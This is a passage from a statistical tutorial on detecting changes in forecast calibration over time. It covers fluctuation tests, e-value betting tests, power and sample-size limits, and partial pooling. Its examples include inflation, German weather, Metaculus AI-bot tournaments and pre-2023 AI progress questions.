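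The p-value could not have been smaller for this record, because so few blocks can be arranged in only a few orders. Shorter blocks would allow more orders but would break up the cluster of misses. A sensible minimum length is the time over which forecasts share information, such as four quarters for quarterly forecasts of annual inflation. Questions that the forecaster answered together or that depend on the same event should stay in the same block. If this leaves only four or five blocks, the record probably cannot show when calibration changed.

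### Fluctuation tests

Economists have developed a rolling-window test for longer records. Giacomini and Rossi introduced this "fluctuation test" in 2010 to compare the accuracy of two forecasting models when their relative performance may change over time. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, adapted it to test a single forecaster for bias and other predictable errors.

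To test for bias, the analyst moves a window of m forecasts through the record and computes the following statistic at each position j:

W_j = m b_j² / V.

Here b_j is the average error in the window and V is the variance of the errors, adjusted for correlation between nearby errors. The test statistic is the largest W_j. A calibrated forecaster's average error is zero in every window, so the test rejects calibration if the bias in any single window is large enough.

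The threshold must allow for the number of windows examined. In a single window chosen in advance, W_j exceeds 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. A record of 100 forecasts contains five non-overlapping windows of 20, and keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% across only those five would require a threshold of 6.6. The other 76 windows overlap with these but add chances of a false alarm, so the correct threshold is higher still. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 8 and the worst window has an average error of 4, W_j is 20 × 16/64 = 5. This would be significant for a window chosen in advance, but not for the largest of 81 values.

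Rossi and Sekhposyan applied the test to forecasts of US inflation from the Federal Reserve's staff, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip Economic Indicators, another survey of private forecasters. In 2000, Romer and Romer had tested the whole record and found no evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were biased. The fluctuation test found more evidence against both the Federal Reserve's forecasts and the private ones. All three sources predicted too little inflation in the 1970s, when oil prices repeatedly rose unexpectedly, and too much in the 1980s and 1990s, when the Federal Reserve was working to bring inflation down, so the errors cancelled out on average.

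This agrees with Croushore's findings from sub-samples of the survey forecasts, although the two analyses are not independent because they cover much of the same history. Neither shows that forecasters made avoidable mistakes. If oil shocks were unforecastable, several in one decade would produce a run of errors in the same direction even from a forecaster who used all the available information. The adjustment for correlated errors helps account for this, but a few decades of data contain only a few such episodes.

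The fluctuation test is less powerful than an ordinary test when the bias is constant, because each window uses only part of the record. Rossi and Sekhposyan's simulations show this loss of power in small samples. The simulations also suggest that a test designed for a single reversal may detect one better than a search over rolling windows.

The analyst should test the forecasts themselves for a change in calibration, rather than look for changes in the forecasting model or in the economy and assume that calibration changed at the same time. Rossi, in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, advises against that assumption because a change in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance.

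### Betting against the forecaster

The reordering and fluctuation tests assume that the record is complete. An analyst who repeats either one every month and stops as soon as the result is significant will again get too many false alarms. Tests based on e-values avoid this problem.

An e-value is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster's stated probabilities at the odds they imply. If the probabilities are right, the bets are fair, so the sceptic's expected capital never exceeds $1, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The sceptic can therefore check the capital after every outcome and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20. In general, the threshold in dollars is one divided by the significance level, so a 1% test requires $100.

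Suppose the sceptic suspects that a forecaster's 80% intervals will miss 40% of the time instead of 20%. A miss multiplies the sceptic's capital by 0.4/0.2 = 2 and a hit multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the intervals miss 20% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. The same method works for yes/no questions. If the forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and the sceptic thinks 80% is right, the capital is multiplied by 0.8/0.7 if the event happens and by 0.2/0.3 if it doesn't.

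In the record with eight misses scattered over the first 20 forecasts, this sceptic's capital reaches $10.80 after forecast 19, which is not enough to reject calibration at the 5% level, even though the sceptic guessed the miss rate in the first half exactly. The capital then falls to less than $0.03 because the last 20 forecasts are all hits. Comparing the two halves with Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.003, but that requires the complete record and a boundary fixed in advance. Allowing a check after every forecast considerably reduces power.

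### Fitting the bet to past PIT values

A sceptic usually doesn't know in advance what kind of miscalibration to bet on. Arnold and colleagues let the past record decide. Calibrated forecasts have PIT values with a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Any other density f on this range therefore defines a fair bet, in which a PIT value z multiplies the capital by f(z). They mainly use the beta family of densities:

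f(z) = z^(a−1) (1 − z)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is a constant that makes the total area equal to 1. With a = b = 1 the density is flat. Other settings produce the slopes, humps and U shapes familiar from PIT histograms. The densities 2u in DIRECTION and 6u(1 − u) in WIDTH are both members of the family.

Before each outcome, the method fits a and b to all the earlier PIT values. If those PIT values have tended to be high, for example, the fitted density might be 2z. A PIT value of 0.9 would then multiply the capital by 1.8, and a value of 0.2 would multiply it by 0.4. The running e-value is the product of these multipliers. The method sets the first ten multipliers to 1 because a density fitted to only a few points would be erratic. It also skips PIT values of exactly 0 or 1 because they could permanently reduce the capital to zero.

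In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found this test about as powerful as conventional ones. It detected intervals of the wrong width better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did, but was worse at detecting bias. In this comparison, the sceptic could stop as soon as the capital reached 20. If the analyst looks only at the final e-value, the test is less powerful than conventional tests.

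A variant handles forecasters who publish only a few quantiles, so that each outcome has a range of possible PIT values. The sceptic splits the money between two bets. One wins if even the lowest possible PIT values are too high, and the other wins if even the highest are too low.

### Forecasts more than one step ahead

Multiplying the results of successive bets is valid only if each outcome is known before the next bet. Overlapping forecasts don't meet this condition. A forecaster who predicts inflation three months ahead every month issues two more forecasts before learning how the first one turned out.

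Arnold and colleagues deal with this by separating the forecasts into interleaved sequences. For monthly forecasts three months ahead, one sequence contains the forecasts for January, April, July and October, another contains those for February, May, August and November, and the third contains the rest. Each sequence has its own fitted densities and running product. The e-value is the average of these products.

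The average is valid on a date fixed in advance, but not if the sceptic stops whenever it crosses the usual threshold. The sceptic may already have seen enough of a three-month period to guess how the pending bets will turn out, and could use this to stop at a favourable moment. Arnold and colleagues therefore average the highest values the sequences have reached so far, and divide by 2.718 × ln(h) for forecasts h steps ahead before comparing the result with the usual threshold. For a 5% test, the average of the highest values must reach about 60 for three-step forecasts and 135 for twelve-step forecasts, instead of 20.

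Each sequence also contains only a fraction of the data. With monthly forecasts twelve months ahead, there are twelve sequences and each gains one outcome a year. If each needs ten outcomes before betting begins, the test cannot detect anything in the first ten years.

### Wind, temperature and rain in Germany

Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts made one, two and three days ahead for 22 German weather stations. The forecasts came from an ensemble of 50 model runs, with statistical corrections fitted to data up to 2008. The evaluation ran from 2009 to March 2014 and covered almost 1,900 days per station. With so much data, they fitted more flexible densities than the beta family and used the first year solely to estimate a starting density.

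The one-day-ahead forecasts of wind gusts at Schwerin were biased throughout the record, and the bias changed direction around the end of 2011. The running e-value was above 10 million at that point, but it was close to zero by the end of the record. The PIT histogram for the full period was also almost flat, so an analyst who looked only at the final results would have found nothing wrong.

The 2011 rejection of calibration remains valid even though the e-value later collapsed. If the forecasts had been calibrated, the e-value would have had at most a one in 10 million chance of ever reaching 10 million, even temporarily.

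Two other stations show how to read the path of an e-value. At Helgoland, evidence against the one-day temperature forecasts accumulated mainly between January and June of each year, when temperatures tended to be higher than predicted. The forecasts for July to December were fairly well calibrated. The statistical corrections were fitted separately for April to September and October to March, so the split did not match the months in which the forecasts were miscalibrated. At Mannheim, the e-value for the two-day rainfall forecasts rose steadily to 100,000 because the forecasts were too narrow throughout.

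### Inflation forecasts since 1986

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the method to monthly inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They compared nine forecasting models at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The US evaluation is the longest, with 470 monthly forecasts from 1986 to April 2025. For each month, they re-estimated the models using only data for earlier months and then produced a new forecast. The forecasts were reconstructed afterwards from data as revised by 2025, not published at the time.

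The clearest case of cancellation comes from a dynamic factor model, which summarizes many economic series in a few common factors. Its one-month-ahead forecasts for the United States were too wide in the 1990s, and the running e-value rose into the tens of thousands. In the early 2000s the e-value fell, even though the forecasts were now too narrow. It rose briefly during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when the forecasts were again too narrow, and then fell again. From 2010 onward the forecasts seem to have been about the right width.

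The PIT histogram for the full period looks roughly flat, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not reject calibration at the 5% level. Grob and colleagues give the test's p-value as 0.97 in their discussion but as 0.097 in their table of results, and one of these is presumably a misprint. A p-value of 0.97 would mean that the errors cancelled almost perfectly, whereas 0.097 would be weak evidence of miscalibration. The highest e-value in the table is 97,000, far above the threshold of 100 for a 1% test.

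This result holds after correcting for the number of models, horizons and economies tested. Nine models, four horizons and three economies make 108 combinations, so a Bonferroni correction would raise the e-value threshold for a 5% test from 20 to 2,160. The dynamic factor model easily exceeds that threshold. So does a simple autoregressive model, whose e-value rose to 18,200, also mostly during the 1990s. The e-value for a forecast of unchanged inflation reached 1,870, just below the threshold.

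| One-month-ahead forecasts | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Highest e-value |
|---|---|---|
| US, dynamic factor model | 0.97 or 0.097 | 97,000 |
| US, autoregressive model | 0.26 | 18,200 |
| US, three Bayesian vector autoregressions | 0.31 to 0.40 | 10²² to 10³¹ |
| Euro area, dynamic factor model | 0.815 | about 10⁷ |

The Bayesian vector autoregressions, which model several economic series jointly, failed differently. Their US forecasts were too narrow, most seriously during the financial crisis, and the evidence of miscalibration was overwhelming. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not detect it, probably because the test is insensitive to errors in width, as Arnold and colleagues found in simulations. The test's result is therefore not good evidence that errors in different periods cancelled out.

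In the euro area, the dynamic factor model's e-value stayed near 1 for most of the record. It began to rise sharply in late 2022, when inflation was far more volatile than the model predicted, and reached about 10 million. In the pooled test, the long calibrated period had diluted this short failure. The e-value could still rise because the sceptic had lost little money in the earlier years.

The e-values were not always more sensitive than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. One-month-ahead euro-area forecasts from a distributional random forest, a machine-learning method, were too wide overall. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected calibration with a p-value of 0.004, while the e-value rose to 100 early on but was below 1 for most of the record. At longer horizons, the test gave a small p-value in several cases where the e-value hardly changed. Some of those p-values may be misleading, since the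 standard test assumes independent PIT values and the forecasts overlap. But the e-values also lose a lot of power at long horizons, so their failure to rise there is weak evidence of calibration.

### How evidence drains away after a reversal

Grob and colleagues emphasize that a falling e-value does not mean that calibration has improved. In the early 2000s, the sceptic was still betting that the dynamic factor model's forecasts were too wide, because they had mostly been too wide until then. When the forecasts became too narrow, these bets lost money.

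A reversal can destroy evidence much faster than it accumulated. In the first period of DIRECTION, the PIT density is 2u. A sceptic who bets on this density multiplies the capital by a typical factor of 1.21 per forecast, so it takes about 24 forecasts to turn $1 into $100. After the reversal, the same bet multiplies the capital by a typical factor of 0.45, so six forecasts wipe out the gains. Refitting the density after every outcome would slow the loss but cannot prevent it if the errors eventually cancel.

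The running product in the beta method cannot exceed the likelihood ratio of the best single beta density fitted afterwards to all the PIT values so far. When a new value arrives, the density used to bet on it is still a candidate for the best fit, so the likelihood of the best fit grows by at least the same factor as the sceptic's capital. If errors in different periods have cancelled to leave a flat histogram, no beta density fits much better than the flat one, and the capital must have returned to a low level. The final e-value is therefore almost as poor as a pooled test at detecting errors that cancel, and the analyst has to look at the whole path of the capital and its highest point.

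This works only if the first period is long enough for the capital to reach the threshold before the reversal. If the capital peaks at 10 and then collapses, the analyst cannot validly reject the null hypothesis, however miscalibrated the forecasts are in the second period.

### Restarts and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to open a new account with $1 at the start of each year and fit its bets only to that year's PIT values, so that losses from one year don't affect the next. If the analyst tests each account separately, ten accounts give ten chances of a false alarm, so an account must reach $200 rather than $20 for a 5% test. Alternatively, the analyst could divide a single dollar into ten equal shares, start betting with one share each year, and reject when the total reaches $20.

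The higher threshold delays detection. In DIRECTION, a sceptic with the right bet needs about 16 forecasts to multiply the capital by 20 and about 27 to multiply it by 200. With only ten or twenty forecasts a year, an account that lasts one year would rarely reach the higher threshold, so it is better to let each account continue after the next one opens.

Restarts would have helped in the 40-forecast example. Suppose the sceptic bets 50 cents on a 40% miss rate from the beginning and saves the other 50 cents for the second half. The sceptic then bets the savings on a 5% miss rate, so each hit multiplies them by 0.95/0.8 = 1.19. Twenty hits turn the 50 cents into $15.55. The total is still below $20, but it is about 600 times the amount left by the original bet alone. The sceptic must make this plan before the second half begins, because choosing the restart date afterwards would mean searching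 for a boundary again.

The sceptic can also fit the density only to recent PIT values, such as the last 50, so that the bets change sides sooner after a reversal. This is valid because the sceptic may use past outcomes in any way. But densities fitted to fewer values are less accurate, and inaccurate bets lose money even when the miscalibration is constant.

Suppose the sceptic puts half the money on a permanent bet that the forecasts are too wide and half on a permanent bet that they are too narrow. If the forecasts are too wide at first, the second bet will have lost most of its value by the time they become too narrow. The sceptic can avoid this by moving a small share of the total from the richer bet to the poorer one after every outcome. This slightly slows the growth of the winning bet but keeps some money available for a reversal on any date.

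## How many forecasts a verdict on one period needs

The record of 40 forecasts gave clear results in several tests because its coverage was as uneven as possible and each half contained 20 forecasts. Many real records contain only five or ten resolved questions a year, and with so few, an analyst can rarely tell a miscalibrated period from an unlucky one.

### The same coverage in shorter records

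Suppose the record becomes shorter but coverage stays at 60% in the first half and 100% in the second. Fisher's exact test then gives these two-sided p-values:

| Hits in the first half | Hits in the second half | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.003 |
| 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.44 |

In the shortest record, two of the ten forecasts miss. Those misses can fall in 45 ways, and in 20 of them both are in the same half. A difference of 40 percentage points between the two halves' hit rates is therefore unremarkable.

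A confidence interval shows the same problem for a single period. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin B. Wilson, contains every true coverage rate that an approximate test would not reject. If c is the observed coverage of n forecasts, the 95% interval is

[c + z²/2n ± z √(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten 80% intervals in one period, and eight of them contain the outcome. The observed coverage is exactly 80%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 49% to 94%, so the true rate could plausibly be 50% or 90%. With 40 hits in 50 forecasts, the confidence interval is still 67% to 89%.

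### The power to detect under-coverage

Power is the probability that a test detects a miscalibration of a given size. To calculate it, the analyst finds which results would lead the test to reject calibration, then works out how often a forecaster with that miscalibration would produce them.

With ten intervals at a nominal level of 80%, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects calibration at 5 or fewer hits, because a calibrated forecaster has a 3.3% chance of 5 or fewer and a 12.1% chance of 6 or fewer. If true coverage is only 60%, the chance of 5 or fewer hits is 37%, so the test misses this large error almost two times in three.

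The table gives the power for other cases, with separate one-sided tests for under-coverage and over-coverage. All the forecasts are independent.

| | 10 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 50 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits that show under-coverage | 5 or fewer | 12 or fewer | 34 or fewer | 72 or fewer |
| Power if true coverage is 60% | 37% | 58% | 90% | over 99% |
| Power if true coverage is 70% | 15% | 23% | 43% | 70% |
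| Hits that show over-coverage | none possible | 20 | 45 or more | 87 or more |
| Power if true coverage is 90% | 0% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Power if true coverage is 95% | 0% | 36% | 96% | over 99% |

Researchers often aim for 80% power. By that standard, 20 forecasts are too few to detect an error of 20 percentage points, and even 100 are too few to detect coverage of 70%.

An extra forecast can reduce power, because hits come in whole numbers. With 11 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would get 6 or fewer hits 5.04% of the time, just above the 5% limit. The test can therefore reject calibration only at 5 or fewer hits, and its power against 60% coverage falls from 37% with 10 forecasts to 25% with 11.

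Testing several periods makes detection harder. After a Bonferroni correction for five periods, the power to detect 60% coverage drops to 17% with 10 forecasts, 40% with 20 and 76% with 50.

Comparing two periods also requires a lot of data unless the difference is extreme. If true coverage is 60% in one period and 100% in the other, Fisher's test at the 5% level detects the difference 9% of the time with 5 forecasts in each period, 37% with 10 and 95% with 20. But if coverage is 70% and 90%, detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 60 to 70 forecasts in each period.

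### Why over-coverage needs a minimum number of forecasts

Intervals that are too wide can be impossible to detect in a short record. If a period has ten forecasts with 80% intervals, the strongest possible evidence that the intervals are too wide is that all ten contain the outcome. A calibrated forecaster would get that result 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time.

For a nominal level q, a perfect score is significant at the one-sided 5% level only if qⁿ is at most 0.05. This gives a minimum number of forecasts:

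| Nominal level | Minimum number of forecasts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |

Below the minimum number of forecasts, even infinitely wide intervals would pass the test, and at the minimum, a single miss prevents a rejection. Over-coverage is much easier to check when a forecaster publishes 50% intervals as well as 90% intervals, because the minimum is lower for 50% intervals.

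Under-coverage can be detected in a shorter record than over-coverage. Three misses in three 80% intervals would occur only 0.8% of the time if the intervals were calibrated. This advantage disappears in longer records. With 50 forecasts, the test has 62% power against coverage of 90% but 43% against coverage of 70%, because hit counts vary less when the hit rate is close to 100%.

### Forecasts that miss together

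All these figures assume independent outcomes. The effective sample size measures how much information correlated forecasts contain. To derive it, let each forecast count as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, with variance v, and let every pair of forecasts have correlation r. The total number of hits has variance

nv + n(n − 1)rv.

Dividing by n² gives the variance of coverage, v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Coverage based on m independent forecasts would have variance v/m. The two are equal when

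m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 20 forecasts and a correlation r of 0.1, the effective sample size is 20/2.9, or about 7. With r at 0.3, it is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding forecasts can never raise it above 1/r, so when r is 0.1, a thousand questions about the same period provide less information than ten independent ones.

A correlation of 0.1 could easily arise, for example if the hit rate were 67% in half of the years and 93% in the other half. A correlation of 0.3 would arise if the hit rate were 36% in one year out of five and 91% in the others.

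Ignoring the correlation produces more false alarms. With 20 forecasts, the test for under-coverage rejects a calibrated forecaster 3% of the time if the outcomes are independent. In a standard model where each period's hit rate is drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 80%, the false alarm rate rises to 14% for a correlation of 0.1 and 21% for a correlation of 0.3.

Correlation often comes from a shared cause, such as a pandemic that affects forecasts of travel, employment and oil prices at once. It also often comes from overlapping horizons, which can leave 20 consecutive quarterly forecasts of annual inflation with an effective sample size of only about 5 for measuring bias.

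The forecaster's model of the world is a third source, and probably the hardest to notice. Someone who underestimates how quickly computing becomes cheaper may forecast too low on questions that seem unrelated. The forecasting platform Metaculus similarly notes that being wrong about a basic driver of AI, such as access to hardware, can affect forecasts of when much more capable systems will arrive.

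Comparisons made on the same questions are correlated too. Metaculus ran eight pairs of AI forecasting bots, each with a standard version and one that did more reasoning. The version with more reasoning scored better in all eight pairs. If the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times, but Metaculus cautions that they are not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions.

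The effective sample size also depends on what the analyst measures. If normally distributed errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the hits for central 80% intervals have a correlation of only about 0.16. Twenty such forecasts count as about five independent ones for judging coverage but fewer than two for judging bias, so a run of errors in one direction can be weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

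Adding questions about separate causes raises the effective sample size more than adding questions about the same cause. Suppose 20 forecasts come in five batches of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each batch and none between batches. The effective sample size is 8. Doubling the size of every batch raises it only to 8.9, while doubling the number of batches raises it to 16.

### Getting more information from each outcome

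PIT values can reveal miscalibration with fewer forecasts than hit counts can. Suppose the forecasts are normal with the right centre, but the true standard deviation is 1.52 times the stated one, so that the 80% intervals have 60% coverage. The analyst can convert each PIT value into a distance from the forecast's centre, measured in stated standard deviations, then square these distances and add them up. A one-sided 5% test based on this sum has much higher power than counting hits:

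| | 10 forecasts | 20 forecasts | 50 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting hits | 37% | 58% | 90% |
| Using PIT values | 64% | 85% | 99% |

This case is favourable because the test matches the error exactly. A more general test would gain less. A few outcomes far in the tails can also dominate a sum of squares.

Forecasters don't always publish the full distribution. Some time-series foundation models predict only a fixed set of quantiles, according to *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*. Even a few quantiles recover much of the missing information. The next table shows how much of the information in a full PIT value each kind of record retains, for normal forecasts with small errors.

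| What the analyst records | Information about bias | Information about width |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss for the 80% interval | 0% | 63% |
| Below, inside or above the 80% interval | 62% | 63% |
| Position among the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles | 94% | 69% |
| The same, with the 5th and 95th percentiles added | 96% | 82% |

A share of 63% means that 100 forecasts provide about as much information as 63 with full PIT values. The middle quantiles are mainly useful for measuring bias and the extreme ones for measuring width. All nine quantile checks on a forecast use the same outcome, so 20 forecasts do not provide 180 independent observations.

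Asking many short-horizon questions increases the number of outcomes that can be scored within a period. For example, the Metaculus tournament for AI bots produced 297 scored questions about events due to resolve between January and May 2026. Its organizers weighted some questions differently to counteract possible correlation between outcomes.

However, good calibration on questions that resolve within weeks may not carry over to longer horizons. Someone can be well calibrated about next month's petrol price but badly overconfident about technology in 2035. Short-horizon questions are most useful when they test an assumption that the long-range forecasts also rely on, such as the growth rate of computing power.

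A very large record can show errors in particular subjects that would be missed in a small one. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

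### Partial pooling

If a period contains too few forecasts, data from the other periods can help to estimate its coverage. An estimate based only on the period's own data is very noisy, while using the overall coverage rate for every period assumes that coverage never changed. Partial pooling is a compromise. In a hierarchical model, each period has its own coverage rate, and these rates vary around a common average. The model pulls each period's estimate towards that average, more strongly when the period has few forecasts.

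Suppose five periods of ten forecasts have 9, 8, 5, 10 and 8 hits. The total is 40 in 50, or 80%, and the third period has 50% coverage. The analyst can represent prior beliefs about coverage in a typical period as s imaginary forecasts, 80% of them hits. (This is a beta distribution with an average of 80%.) The estimate for a period with h hits in n forecasts is then

(0.8s + h) / (s + n).

With s = 10, the estimate for the third period is (8 + 5)/20 = 65%, but this depends heavily on s:

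| Imaginary forecasts, s | Assumed standard deviation of coverage between periods | Estimated coverage in the third period | Probability that its coverage is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 points | 60% | 96% |
| 10 | 12 points | 65% | 93% |
| 40 | 6 points | 74% | 83% |

The estimate also depends on the assumed average. If experience with similar forecasters suggests 70% instead of 80%, using ten imaginary forecasts gives an estimate of 60%.

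A full hierarchical model estimates the average and the spread from the record. In this example, the coverage rates of the five periods have a variance of 0.035, and chance would account for about 0.016 of that. The rest suggests that true coverage varies with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. This corresponds to s of about 7 and gives an estimate of 62% for the third period's coverage.

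But five periods are too few to estimate the spread reliably. If coverage never changed, chance would still produce this much variation about 7% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with no variation, in which case the best estimate for every period would be 80%. The analyst should report results for several plausible priors, not just the software's default.

Partial pooling can also hide the error the analyst is looking for. If the prior strongly favors the periods being alike, overcoming it takes a lot of data from the one bad period. Such a prior is reasonable if the forecaster's methods and the questions stayed the same, but hard to defend if either changed.

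The model also cannot show why one period was worse. Assuming ten imaginary forecasts is mathematically the same as assuming a correlation of 1/11, or about 0.09, between hits in the same period. The same hits can therefore come from a forecaster whose judgment varied or from a calibrated forecaster exposed to shared shocks. Only evidence other than the hits could distinguish the two explanations.

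### When a test does not reject calibration

A test may fail to reject calibration because it has too little power. With ten 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster passes the test for under-coverage 97% of the time, but a forecaster with 60% coverage also passes 63% of the time. Passing is only about 1.5 times as likely for the calibrated forecaster, so it provides almost no evidence of calibration. With 50 forecasts, passing is about ten times as likely for the calibrated forecaster, so it provides some evidence of calibration.

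When Metaculus evaluated its community's forecasts on 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, it had too little data to call them badly calibrated, though it did not claim that they were perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.207 (lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25). In a simulation with perfectly calibrated forecasts and independent outcomes, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

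The simulation shows that the score was unremarkable for a calibrated forecaster. The score is evidence of calibration only if it would also be unlikely for a miscalibrated forecaster, and checking this requires a second simulation with miscalibrated forecasts.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst chooses a margin within which miscalibration is too small to matter, then has to reject the possibility that the true error lies outside it. For example, the analyst might decide that coverage between 70% and 90% is close enough to 80%. The analyst must then reject both coverage of 70% or less and coverage of 90% or more, each with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

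With 50 forecasts, this test cannot reject both 70% and 90% coverage, because rejecting 70% requires at least 41 hits and rejecting 90% requires at most 40. With 100 forecasts, it rejects both if there are 78 to 84 hits, which a forecaster with exactly 80% coverage achieves 61% of the time. Raising that chance to about 80% takes roughly 150 independent forecasts, or about 550 if the margin is narrowed from ten points to five.

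The analyst must choose the margin before seeing the result, because a wide enough margin makes almost any forecaster look calibrated. The margin should depend on how people will use the forecasts. A ten-point margin might be acceptable for planning a budget but would be too wide for a bank setting aside capital.

A claim that two forecasters are equally good also needs a margin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes this claim about AI systems and people with outstanding forecasting records, and readers need to know how large a difference would still count as parity to evaluate it.

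### Two FutureEval seasons

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments provide a real example of two periods that a test could not distinguish. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") competes against a team of AI bots. Ben Wilson (2026) reported the spring 2026 results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

The tournaments measure relative accuracy rather than calibration, but the statistical problem is the same. To score the bot team on a yes/no question, they divide the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiply the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a score of −20 means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the Pros'.

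| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

Metaculus points out that the bots' true score could have been −15 throughout, although the first four scores seem to show them falling further behind. A homogeneity test based on the published intervals is consistent with a constant true score, with a p-value of about 0.3 and a weighted average of −14.9.

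The improvement after that is much clearer. Metaculus gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead in the second quarter of 2025, but by spring 2026 that lead had almost disappeared. The two seasons had 93 and 99 shared questions, and their scores differ by 19 points, or about four standard errors. About a hundred questions per period were therefore enough to detect a change of that size.

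*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team's score rose from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer, with a p-value of 0.784 for the change. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from about −6 to +8. There were too few forecasts to detect a change of one point, and the bots may have improved or worsened considerably relative to the Pros.

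With this standard error, a change would have had to be about ten points to have an 80% chance of being significant. To detect a one-point change equally often, Metaculus would need about a hundred times as many questions in each season. Even then, a significant change might not mean the bots had become better forecasters, because the questions also differ between seasons.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is weaker evidence that the teams were equally accurate. If the equivalence margin had been five points in either direction, an equivalence test at the 5% level would have required the 90% confidence interval to lie between −5 and 5. The spring interval, about −4.3 to 1.8, lies within that range, but the summer interval, about −5.6 to 5.0, extends below it.

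The verdict can also depend on the choice of statistic. In spring, the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average difference in score was close to zero. A test that counts only who won each question would give a p-value of about 0.01 in favour of the Pros. Metaculus warns against treating the spring result as a tie.

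## Forecasts of AI progress made before 2023

Nearly all the forecasts in this section predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they show how people judged a field that has since changed a great deal, not how well anyone forecasts AI today. The records are also small, and many of their outcomes depended on the same few AI systems.

### Metaculus questions up to 2021

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction". In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon reviewed the platform's AI questions. Metaculus later recommended his review as a complement to its own. Of 259 questions, 64 had resolved and were relevant to the pace of progress: 16 numeric, 41 yes/no and 7 date questions. Dillon counted each question once, using the community prediction a quarter of the way through the question's life.

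Of the 16 outcomes on the numeric questions, eight implied faster progress than the median forecast and eight implied slower progress, though Dillon also counted an outcome as "faster" if it looked worse for AI safety. But only 2 of the 16 fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecasts, where half should have been. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the probability of two or fewer would be 137/65,536, or about 0.002.

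Both outcomes inside their intervals were slightly on the slow side. Therefore, eight of the misses were on the fast side and six were on the slow side, compared with four on each side for a calibrated forecaster.

The questions were probably not independent. If the hits had a correlation of 0.1, the probability of two or fewer would rise to about 0.04, which is still fairly good evidence of under-coverage. But the review did not divide the outcomes by date, so it cannot show whether the intervals were too narrow throughout or biased in opposite directions at different times. Subject matter seems to have had some effect, since both hits were on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a given year. Those numbers are easier to extrapolate than, for example, the number of supercomputers that will reach a certain speed.

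Each yes/no question was about whether some development would happen by a given date less than a year away. The probabilities added up to 17.5 events, but only 11 happened. If the probabilities were right and the events were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%, so the community may have expected too much progress. But when Dillon used a more cautious forecast, the 25th percentile of users' probabilities, the chance was 25%.

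The Brier score for the same 41 questions was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so it gave no sign of miscalibration. The two results are compatible because they measure different errors. The difference between the actual and expected Brier scores is the average of (outcome − p)(1 − 2p), the measure of overconfidence described earlier for yes/no forecasts. It can be close to zero even when the forecasts are biased.

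Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than the median forecast. This would be expected even if the forecasts were calibrated, because questions about events that happen early resolve first. Including the 34 open questions, the community's quartiles implied between 5.75 and 16 events by the time of the review. Seven had happened, which gives no sign that progress was faster than expected.

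Dillon found only weak evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. The record was also incomplete. One question writer with many overdue AI questions had promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but had not done so 18 months later.

### Metaculus's own analysis in 2023

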